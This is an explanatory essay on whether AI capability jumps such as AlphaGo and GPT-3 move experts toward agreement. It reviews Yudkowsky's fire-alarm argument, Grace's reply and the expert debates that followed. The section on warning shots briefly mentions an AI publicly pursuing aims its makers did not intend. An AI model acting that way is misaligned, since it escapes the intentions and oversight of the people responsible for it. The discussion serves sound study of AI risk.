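# Do dramatic jumps in AI capability bring experts to agreement?

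## The assumption, and the argument that no event will settle the matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers say it must be able to do every human task and others say every human job, and a forecast depends a good deal on which definition the forecaster uses. Specialists disagree about when AGI will arrive (a forecast of the date is a "timeline"), how dangerous it would be, and what companies and governments should do beforehand.

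AI has advanced partly through capability jumps, which are results that exceed what most specialists expected at the time. Five of them make good test cases. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In 2020 the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text. Late that year DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier programs had. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model, in 2023. In 2026 AI systems proved long-open mathematical theorems in a form that a computer could check step by step.

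Many people expect that some dramatic AI result will be undeniable, and that experts will then agree on what is coming and what to do about it. The strongest argument for this assumption is that, as public evidence about AI accumulates, two experts who start far apart but read the evidence in the same way should end up close together. One very large result could bring them as close in a week as small ones would over years. Acting early also has risks. Rules written for the wrong technology do harm, research on systems nobody has built may turn out useless, and people who raise a false alarm lose some of the credibility they will need for a true one. So if a decisive result is coming and will leave enough time to respond, it is sensible to wait for it.

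Many people seem to be waiting for more evidence that AI is dangerous, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay by writers who already find the arguments for danger strong. ("Existential risk" covers human extinction and comparable, permanent disasters.) The essay attributes this partly to how small the harm AI does now looks next to the harm that worried people predict, which is a fair reason to want more evidence.

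### Four questions about one result

Whether a result is undeniable depends on what one asks about it. Four questions matter here:

1. Did the result happen?
2. Does it measure what it seems to measure?
3. What does it show about the road to general AI?
4. What should be done?

Suppose a company announces that its model got the top score on a country's medical licensing exam. The examiners can quickly confirm the score, but it is harder to tell whether the score reflects medical skill, since the exam questions may have been in the model's training data. A doctor who accepts that the model has the skill may still think that exams are very different from hospital work, and that the result implies nothing about general intelligence. Two researchers who both now expect AGI within ten years can want opposite policies, because one mostly fears an accident and the other mostly fears a government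 with a monopoly on the technology.

Experts can also agree on a later question without agreeing on an earlier one. For example, people with quite different timelines may support the same safety rule, each for their own reasons. Each of the five cases therefore needs a separate verdict on each question, because experts will often agree on one but not the next.

### A moved average and a narrower spread

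Consensus here means a narrow spread of expert answers to the same question. It is easy to confuse with a shift in the average answer, as in the headline "experts now expect AGI sooner". Suppose five experts, A to E, each name the year they expect AGI. The table gives their answers before a capability jump and three ways they might answer after it.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Gap between earliest and latest |
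|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 | 2060 | 40 years |
| Everyone moves ten years | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2050 | 40 years |
| Everyone moves to the middle | 2055 | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2065 | 2060 | 10 years |
| Only A and B move | 2030 | 2035 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 | 2055 | 50 years |

If everyone moves ten years, all five have taken the jump seriously, but they disagree exactly as much as before. If everyone moves to the middle, the average doesn't change and a reporter might conclude that nothing had happened, although the five are now close to consensus. In the row where only A and B move, the average falls by five years, which looks as if the whole field is responding to the jump, but the experts are further apart than before.

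Experts usually answer with a range, so they can agree with one another and still be very uncertain. Five people who each reply "somewhere between five and sixty years from now" are in consensus, though none of them claims to know much. Some of the best-known writing against the assumption is in effect a plea for more experts to share this uncertainty.

### Three students and a vent

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that no result short of AGI itself would bring experts to agreement. He called a result that could do so a fire alarm. His argument starts from a psychology experiment in which a room fills with smoke.

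In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) piped what looked like smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors instructed to stay calm, only 10% did. The most telling version put three real participants together with no instructions. If each had behaved as students did alone, the chance that none of them would report the smoke was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so about 98% of the groups should have produced at least one report. Only three of the eight groups (38%) did. Just one of the 24 people in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant to sit in.

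The two psychologists later asked the participants who had stayed silent what they thought the smoke was. They had taken it for steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or smog let in to imitate city life. Two of them, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them fill in the questionnaire honestly. Nobody described being torn between fear and good manners, and almost all of them said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

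The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group hides a doubt or fear and takes the others' calm as evidence that all is well. A Macmillan social psychology textbook presents the smoke experiment this way, as a case of people treating one another's inaction as information about an ambiguous scene. Three uneasy people can keep each other seated indefinitely this way. The participant's mistake is perhaps forgivable when the others are actors, since two calm companions are some evidence of safety. But in the groups of three real participants, everyone appeared calm even though nobody had a private reason to be.

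In a companion experiment, Darley and Latané put 72 New York University students in separate small rooms for a group discussion, during which each heard another member apparently having a seizure. They could not talk to the other listeners during the seizure or find out how they were responding. According to the Macmillan textbook, everyone who believed they were the only listener went to help, 85% of them before the seizure ended. Of those who believed four others were listening, 31% tried to help before it ended. No one was watching them, so embarrassment cannot be the whole reason people held back. In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky had already given two main causes, pluralistic ignorance and diffusion of responsibility, which is the hope that someone else will go first and bear the burden. If diffusion of responsibility also affects the AI field, an event that removed all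 the embarrassment of worrying would still leave each researcher free to assume that someone else was handling the problem.

### What an alarm adds to the smoke

Yudkowsky supposed that people leave a building for a fire alarm much more readily than the students left the smoky room. He found this odd because an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Such smoke often does mean a fire, but he could not recall any alarm in his life that had meant one. If people hesitated only because they were unsure there was a fire, they should hesitate longer over the alarm.

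His answer was common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. When the bell rings, I know that you hear it too, and I know you will not think me a coward for standing up. When we both see smoke, neither of us may know what the other makes of it. A secret ballot of three nervous students might find that all three suspected a fire. They would have a consensus by the definition above, but they would all stay in their seats.

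Yudkowsky thought that the AI field was in this position, and he offered a test for it. A person believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feels too uncertain to act. The person then imagines that everyone on Earth believes the same 50% and thinks a certain policy is right at those odds. The probability has not changed, so if acting now feels much easier, uncertainty about the timeline was not the reason for the hesitation.

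### Why he expected every sign to be arguable

Yudkowsky was writing against colleagues who held that AGI was too distant for useful work on its safety. As he saw it, they were proposing to wait for an event that none of them had specified. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien fleet due in thirty years, people would start preparing that day. Someone might have good reason to wait until year ten, but they would have a schedule of tasks and dates, and Yudkowsky saw no such schedules for AGI.

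Yudkowsky then asked whether anyone would see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of one. Yudkowsky granted that other people had said "fifty years" and been right, but he argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. A twenty-sided die illustrates this. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls at the start, after a hundred failures, and just before the final roll, so even a forecaster who makes no mistake gets no warning.

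The historical evidence for this is thin, because Yudkowsky relied on two famous men who misjudged their own success and did not count the technologies whose arrival specialists predicted correctly. Past progress in AI may also give some information about how much further there is to go, and much of the later dispute is about whether it does.

Most forecasters are also worse placed than Fermi was. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, while a typical expert consults what he or she knows, finds no way to build the thing, and says "decades". The same expert judges difficulty by this year's tools. Yudkowsky put the usual lag at about five years: by then a single graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could barely do with neural networks before. An engineer on a leading project will always find the work hard, because nobody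 pays an engineer that well for easy work, so the feeling of difficulty carries no information about the date. (He also once asked a panel of eminent researchers what AI could not do within two years, and got mostly silence.)

Yudkowsky found three things in articles by prominent scientists that would persuade such people that AGI was close. They would believe it when they could personally see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling hard, or when a machine's intelligence in conversation impressed them in ways they could not explain as engineering. He thought that each of these would happen only just before AGI arrived, or once it already existed. People could respond to any earlier advance by saying that the task had turned out to be easier than it looked. He thought this response was often correct, because the first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people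 had most overestimated. He thought AlphaGo was more significant than that, but conceded that he could not prove it.

Yudkowsky expected signs of AGI to come, but he thought they would all be arguable. In his sketch of the last years before AGI, researchers would publish many papers, and it would become respectable to say that AGI was fifteen years away, and then ten. Heads of laboratories would still be writing articles against alarmism, on the grounds that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Language models have since done both, so those objections no longer apply. The cases from 2023 and 2026 can show whether new ones replaced them.

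In his last step, he argued that an organisation that ignores a clear problem for years is failing in several ways at once, and that one more shock will not fix them all. He calls this the law of continued failure. His example is that a country that lets people guard their bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent at security after the next hundred million passwords leak. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it comes close to implying that institutions never learn from disasters, and some plainly have.

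The argument mixes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that no sign will show experts how much time is left, which a survey of forecasts can test. The second is that no sign will make it common knowledge that acting is respectable. Testing that requires evidence about what people were willing to say in public and whether they expected others to back them.

### People who stay put when the bell rings

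Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, accepted about half of Yudkowsky's essay and rejected the part about alarms. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts and has run large surveys of AI researchers, began by asking whether fire alarms get people out of buildings.

People often don't leave when they hear a fire alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm sounded too, and the participants who sat with calm actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, some of them growing more nervous, and moved quickly once a person in a warden's vest ordered them out. Grace also cites the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals first. She is unsure how well the evidence supports that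 explanation, and the films are closer to anecdote than to data. They still pose a problem for the common-knowledge account, because if everybody knows that people sometimes ignore the alarm, hearing it cannot assure anyone that others will approve of leaving.

Grace thinks that alarms, when they work, do so in several ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is hard to bear. In schools and dormitories, someone in authority has decided beforehand that everyone leaves, and will be annoyed with those who stay. An alarm also gives cautious people a justification besides their own fear. This last kind of help comes in degrees. A researcher worried about AI can cite a survey or a demonstration of GPT-3 and feel slightly less foolish, even if the whole field doesn't change its mind at once.

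She then gives her own account of how groups respond to danger. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Someone else sniffs and says maybe. A third person goes to look. Each remark makes a slightly more serious one possible, until the group is either alarmed or reassured. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. The first person to leave risks some reputation on there being a fire, so the next person risks less by following.

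According to Grace, concern about other dangers mostly grew this way. The nearest thing to an alarm for the ozone layer was a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, after which several countries banned the chemicals responsible. But the report came about because some scientists were already worried and had investigated. Biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) after a few of them had raised doubts about certain experiments, and other scientists opposed them until the end. Climate change has had many supposed alarms, but none has been decisive. Worry about Covid rose and fell, and people never agreed on how much caution was right. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, which seems like an unmistakable signal, had not brought a Japanese surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki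 three days later.

Grace offers these examples as sketches (the ozone one comes from a quick look at Wikipedia), so they are limited evidence. They show that concern and action can build without a single moment of agreement, but they are weaker evidence that the action comes in time. Covid killed millions while people argued about masks, and the climate is still warming. Grace partly concedes this, writing that the gradual process does not look obviously adequate and that, for AI in particular, she suspects the coordinated moment to act will come too late.

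Grace also questions whether shame about fear explains how the students in the smoky room behaved. The cause may be less shame about fear than a dislike of standing out, which also keeps people from wearing a cape in the street or correcting a professor's equation in front of a class. Shame about fear would always push AI experts to look calm, whereas a dislike of standing out would push them towards whatever their colleagues already think. Members of a worried camp could then find it as hard to voice doubt as others find it to voice worry. Grace expects such camps to form, each fairly unaffected by the other's mockery, as happened in some of her examples, especially climate change.

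### Warning shots

Much of the discussion since has instead used the term "warning shot", often loosely. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used it to mean an event that makes a substantial share of governments, researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. He later specified that the event must change the minds of more than half of those who had been dismissive. A reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by frightening people. It defines a fire alarm as a sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, and notes that many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses the term for a public display of misalignment that does not end in ruin,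 where misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. These definitions share the idea of an event, usually harmful but short of catastrophe, that could move people to act on a larger AI risk.

Kokotajlo's definition of a warning shot includes people's reaction to the event, and *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, bases its whole objection on this. It argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, one observer can see a narrow escape where another sees a small bug that engineers have already patched. Someone who promises to worry after a warning shot has therefore promised only to worry once something convinces them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about arguable signs, but about impressive results rather than alarming ones. Capability jumps test the point more cleanly,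 because a won match or a proved theorem counts however people react to it.

### What each view predicts

If the assumption is right, expert answers to all four questions should converge after a big enough jump, converge more after larger jumps, and do so soon enough to be useful. People who had disagreed about the path to general AI would have to start giving similar answers and similar advice. A shift in the average answer would not be enough.

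Yudkowsky's view is compatible with experts agreeing completely that a program won its match, and with average timelines getting shorter, since he expected short timelines to become respectable towards the end. But he predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about what each jump shows and what to do next, with sceptics explaining that this particular task proved easier than it looked. If experts' answers about the path to general AI converged after even one jump, and stayed that way, that would be serious evidence against him.

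Grace does not rule an alarm in or out, so telling her view from his requires looking at how the cases change over time, not at any single case. He expected the field to stay about as uncertain as it was until very near the end. Grace found this confusing because she thinks the evidence and the conversation about it keep changing. If she is right, worry should rise from one case to the next, a few named people should speak early and suffer for it, and those who follow should suffer less. If the field argued in 2026 exactly as it had in 2016, that would be evidence against her view.

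## AlphaGo, 2016

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player usually has about 250 moves to choose from, and the board allows roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). No computer can check that many. Chess programs had handled a smaller version of this problem by looking far ahead and scoring positions with rules that programmers wrote, but nobody had managed to write good scoring rules for Go.

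In 2015 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, and the usual guess was that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. Toby Manning of the British Go Association described this as the general feeling among players in an article in Scientific American, *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, and called beating a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

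AlphaGo combines a search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The policy network proposes moves. It learned to predict what strong human players had done in 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. This self-play stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, here a win or a loss. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The search plays out many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy network rates highly and using the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. Silver and colleagues based the search on Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had already used for about a decade.

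### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played the European champion, Fan Hui, and won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind, by then part of Google, announced the result on 27 January 2016.

Some specialists were more cautious. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved draughts, said AlphaGo's achievement did not yet match that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said the real achievement would be beating a top player, and he would bet on the human in that match. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell expressing a similar reservation, although Russell doubted that human supremacy would last much longer.

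Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, at first expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0. He lost four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The program's 37th move in the second game baffled commentators, and DeepMind's engineers found that the algorithm had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the move persuaded Lee that the program was creative.

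AlphaGo met Schaeffer's standard within seven weeks of his stating it, and none of the critics discussed below disputed the win. Agreement on the first of the four questions is easy because a game of Go has a winner. It probably also helped that people had said beforehand which opponent a program would have to beat.

### How sudden was it?

Francesca Rossi, then a scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but had not expected it so soon. Miles Brundage, who studied progress in AI, thought the surprise was due as much to the forecasts as to the program. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the Lee match, he pointed out that nobody had properly surveyed experts about Go. Rémi Coulom, who designed the program Crazy Stone, had expected a long wait. But when Brundage had asked Michael Bowling a year earlier, Bowling, who had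 essentially solved one form of poker, said superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year.

Brundage then asked how much of the jump came from resources. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two people on a Go program that was also improving quickly with neural networks. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used. AlphaGo was only slightly better than the best older programs when it ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip.

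Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, which is the distance from amateur to professional. Elo rates players by their results, and a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four. Brundage concluded that people should be somewhat less impressed by the suddenness of AlphaGo's progress, at least until they had adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

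His argument about resources is good, but his argument about forecasts is weaker. He complained that the ten-year figure rested on cherry-picked opinions, but a single extrapolation that came out nearly right is also weak evidence. He also conceded that progress had slowed after 2011, so Yamashita might well have given a later date if he had redone the calculation.

The point about hardware can also give people more reason to worry. If more machines can take a program from amateur to professional with the same algorithm, a rich company can produce a jump whenever it chooses to pay for one. Brundage suggested that the same project ten or twenty years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. He also projected from DeepMind's figures that extra computing time might be enough for AlphaGo to reach Lee's level.

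By March, many forecasters thought AlphaGo would probably win. The day before the first game, forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open gave it a 65% chance. Yudkowsky later remembered their figure as 20%, which suggests how easily people exaggerate a surprise when they recall it. The January announcement was the bigger surprise, and the match that most people remember was closer to a confirmation of what many forecasters already expected.

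### Was it another Deep Blue?

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* contrasted AlphaGo's sudden rise with the widely expected challenge to Kasparov by Deep Blue, a machine that could only play chess and had taken a team ten years to build. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, Nielsen noted that people had also called Deep Blue's victory a milestone, and that its technology proved useful for little besides chess.

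Bart Selman, another leading AI researcher, told Conn in January that AlphaGo was the more significant advance in method because it combined deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) with search. Rossi thought the techniques looked general enough to use outside games. Conn asked them again after the first game against Lee, for *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016). Selman now said that progress in AI was clearly accelerating. Russell was struck that AlphaGo could beat every earlier program even with its search switched off, using only its evaluation of positions. All three were already impressed in January and had since become more so.

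Brundage thought the contrast with Deep Blue was oversimplified. AlphaGo's search used some features that people had designed by hand, and its developers knew a great deal about Go. He said he would change his mind if a program reached the same level through self-play alone, and that people should then raise their estimate of how general these methods were.

### LeCun's cake

During the match, a post on the technology site Slashdot announced that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", as Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* reported. He compared intelligence to a cake. The cake itself is unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled, as people and animals mostly do. Supervised learning, from labelled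 examples, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Researchers could make the icing and the cherry, he said, but did not know how to make the cake. (Facebook's own Go program had yet to beat a professional, so he was not a neutral judge, though his employer Mark Zuckerberg congratulated DeepMind on a "historic milestone".)

John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that Monte Carlo tree search works unusually well in Go, so AlphaGo's method might not carry over to games where tree search works badly. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had done poorly on about a quarter of them, and Langford suspected that this was because it explored only small variations on what it was already doing.

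The most sweeping denial came from Jean-Christophe Baillie, founder of Novaquark, in *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), a guest post for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that a general AI must make sense of the world for itself, whereas the designers of programs like AlphaGo supply all the meaning. A later summary, Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017), quotes him as saying there is "no AI without robotics". His objection did not depend on how well a program plays Go, so no match result could have changed his mind.

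LeCun and Langford were disputing press coverage more than their colleagues' views. Langford wrote that people who worked on these methods generally understood their limits. Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed commentators, also said that AlphaGo was not a general AI. The specialists disagreed about how much progress toward general AI AlphaGo represented and how quickly the rest might follow.

### "This is"

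On the day of the January announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was a sign of a short timeline, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. He attributed Go masters' largely intuitive play to a general learning method in the human brain. He argued that if neural networks could now do something similar, and a single design could also learn many Atari games, then current algorithms might be touching the foundations of intelligence. He was alarmed by what AlphaGo's success implied about how hard intelligence is to build, though he did not think this particular technique would lead to AGI.

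He also said that AlphaGo had arrived at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, citing DeepMind's paper. But the paper's abstract reports what people had expected, not a trend, and Yamashita's trend line gave a much earlier date.

A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong discussion, replied that the argument "proves too much". When programs beat professionals at draughts and chess, someone could have said that searching through huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. Chess players and Go players have the same kind of brain, yet chess programs did not lead to Go programs that could beat professionals. The commenter added that people can learn from a single example and cope with a changing world, and that no neural network of the time could. Another commenter answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for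 vision as for most other thinking, so a method that succeeds at vision and then Go should soon succeed at the rest. The first commenter replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry for spreadsheets and video games.

The chess comparison shows that this kind of inference had failed once before, but not that it failed again with AlphaGo, which learned much of what Deep Blue's programmers had put in by hand. Yudkowsky's best defence was that he had said before AlphaGo that a neural network playing Go better than the trend predicted would be a warning sign. But he had said this only in private conversation, so sceptics could not check the claim or agree to the test beforehand.

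### AlphaGo Zero, and two people who moved apart

In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into a system's basic design, or "architecture", could produce such a leap. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms accumulating and trading specialised parts and knowledge.

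Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, said the match supported his side. He argued that one company with one large insight had overtaken everybody, without buying components from the firms that already sold Go programs. He had written most of the post while AlphaGo was winning, and after it lost the fourth game he added that its strange play had partly invalidated what he had said about superhuman Go. Hanson replied that small teams often make sudden gains in a narrow product, but that an AGI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's, and nations improve steadily. He asked for a dataset of software projects showing that AI was different.

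In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and no human games. Its single network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. For each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations and usually finds a better move than the one the network first proposed. The network then learns to imitate the improved choice and predict who won the game, which makes the next round of searching stronger. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero passed the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training, rediscovering standard corner openings that human players had developed and finding strategies they did not have. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) records that it then beat the earlier version 100–0.

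AlphaGo Zero succeeded through self-play alone, which Brundage had asked for. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that this also counted against Hanson. The need for accumulated human knowledge was supposed to hinder rapid gains, but the program played better without centuries of it. Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, and replied that people had the same advantage and still needed centuries to build up their knowledge of the game.

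Hanson was not persuaded, because he said computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, he argued, so finding another tool is little evidence of whether a few would ever be enough. He wanted evidence about the complexity of systems that are strong across many fields, but no such artificial system existed in 2017.

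A reader objected that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence, and the objection seems fair. AlphaGo Zero was both better and simpler than its predecessor, which was more likely on Yudkowsky's view than on Hanson's. But Hanson was right that we can infer little about an economy from a board game with known rules and a clear winner.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and concluded that reality was more extreme than his position. Hanson's position stayed roughly the same. So they disagreed more after seeing the same evidence, like the experts in the last row of the table of timelines.

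### Etzioni's poll

During the match, Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, collected views on what should follow. Russell said that faster progress made the long-term outcome more urgent, and that keeping powerful AI under human control would take an entirely new research discipline. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to talk about fear and mentioned the hopes the result raised for health and space exploration.

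Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was among the firmest on Ganascia's side. He told GeekWire that year that the idea of existential risk from AI had no foundation, since AI systems had only ever done very narrow tasks. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its fellows, all established researchers in the field, when they expected "superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

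AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports answers from 80 fellows. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. The journalist Mike Brown quotes one respondent who acknowledged that single-purpose programs sometimes beat people but said that the world does not divide neatly into single problems.

The poll cannot show whether AlphaGo changed anyone's mind, because there was no earlier round to compare it with. The sources also disagree on its date. AI Impacts dates it to March 2016, the month of the match, while Inverse puts it in the summer.

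Etzioni published the results that September as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had not asked about threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticizing, had reported a survey that did ask about them. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered it saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni treated that answer as beyond the foreseeable horizon and so counted Russell as unworried, although he was one of the field's most worried members.

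Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. In response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell on the rest. He and Russell could give the same survey answer about when superintelligence would arrive and still disagree about whether anyone needed to start preparing for it.

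### Ten years on

By 2026, Sarah Dean was teaching AlphaGo in her reinforcement learning course at Cornell. She describes it as made of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to her students, and largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it a very simple program. Hanson could take this as what one more tool looks like after a decade, while Yudkowsky could argue that simple methods go a long way if something so simple was enough to beat Lee Sedol.

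In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero to about AlphaGo's level in five months with seven graphics chips. QZero used no human games and no search during training. This weakens the suggestion that AlphaGo owed its success to a search method that happens to suit Go, though it isn't evidence about tasks without clear rules. The result is also a rough check on Yudkowsky's five-year lag, after which one graduate student should need only a week. Ten years after AlphaGo, two researchers at a company laboratory needed five months, although they had deliberately chosen an unusual method.

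LeCun's cake analogy has held up better than the other sceptical arguments. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, which is close to the unsupervised learning he said was missing. But he had also said that nobody knew how to do this, and GPT-3 came out only four years later.

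## GPT-3, 2020

A language model stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

The bigger change was that GPT-3 could often do a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular task, which meant training it further on thousands of examples of that task.

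A prompt might list three quiz questions with their answers (the capital of France is Paris, of Spain Madrid, and of Lithuania Vilnius), then ask for the capital of Brazil and leave the answer blank. The most likely next word is "Brasília", so a program that only predicts text will answer the question without any change to its parameters. If the prompt paired English words with French ones, the same program would translate the next word instead.

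Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and usually supplied between 10 and 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was as good as that of any fine-tuned model without documents to consult. GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or just recognises one from its training.

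### Had there been a jump?

Brundage had asked how much of AlphaGo's jump came from hardware. With GPT-3, some experts doubted that there had been a jump at all.

In late May 2020, just after the paper came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called it disappointing. nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and thought it had been a real advance because it showed that much bigger networks of this kind do surprisingly well. But by 2020 this was well known, and other groups had already built models with up to 17 billion parameters, so nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 only repeated the finding at a larger scale. The examples in the prompt also seemed to help less than the paper's title suggested. On one standard set of language tests, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples barely helped. For simple arithmetic the team had supplied 50 worked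 sums, and nostalgebraist asked what anyone could learn about addition from the fiftieth that they hadn't learned from the first 49.

Commenters replied that OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that larger models would become more general, and had now confirmed it. One suspected hindsight and asked what nostalgebraist would have forecast for a model of this size. Nostalgebraist answered that the forecast would have been better scores, in line with the existing trend. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start running out before 100 billion parameters, and was surprised when they did not. Neither seems to have published a numerical forecast, and Gwern knew of nobody who had.

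Experts could also disagree about whether GPT-3 was a jump because the answer depends on what they measure. The average error of language models at predicting text falls smoothly as they grow, and GPT-3's error was close to what the trend predicted. Scores on particular tasks are much less regular. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online exchange about whether GPT-3 was gradual progress, includes the suggestion that the smooth curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. If so, an expert might see a large jump in a single skill even though the average shows none.

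GPT-3 surprised many specialists. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. But the rest of the industry was slow to respond. Five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern could not find a comparable model from another laboratory with more than 17 billion parameters.

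### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern gave the most ambitious reading of the result in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began that May. His argument starts from how a text predictor improves. Its error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings the error down to about 5, learning words brings it to 3 or 4, and the predictor's sentences begin to make sense at around 2. People have an error of about 0.7 bits.

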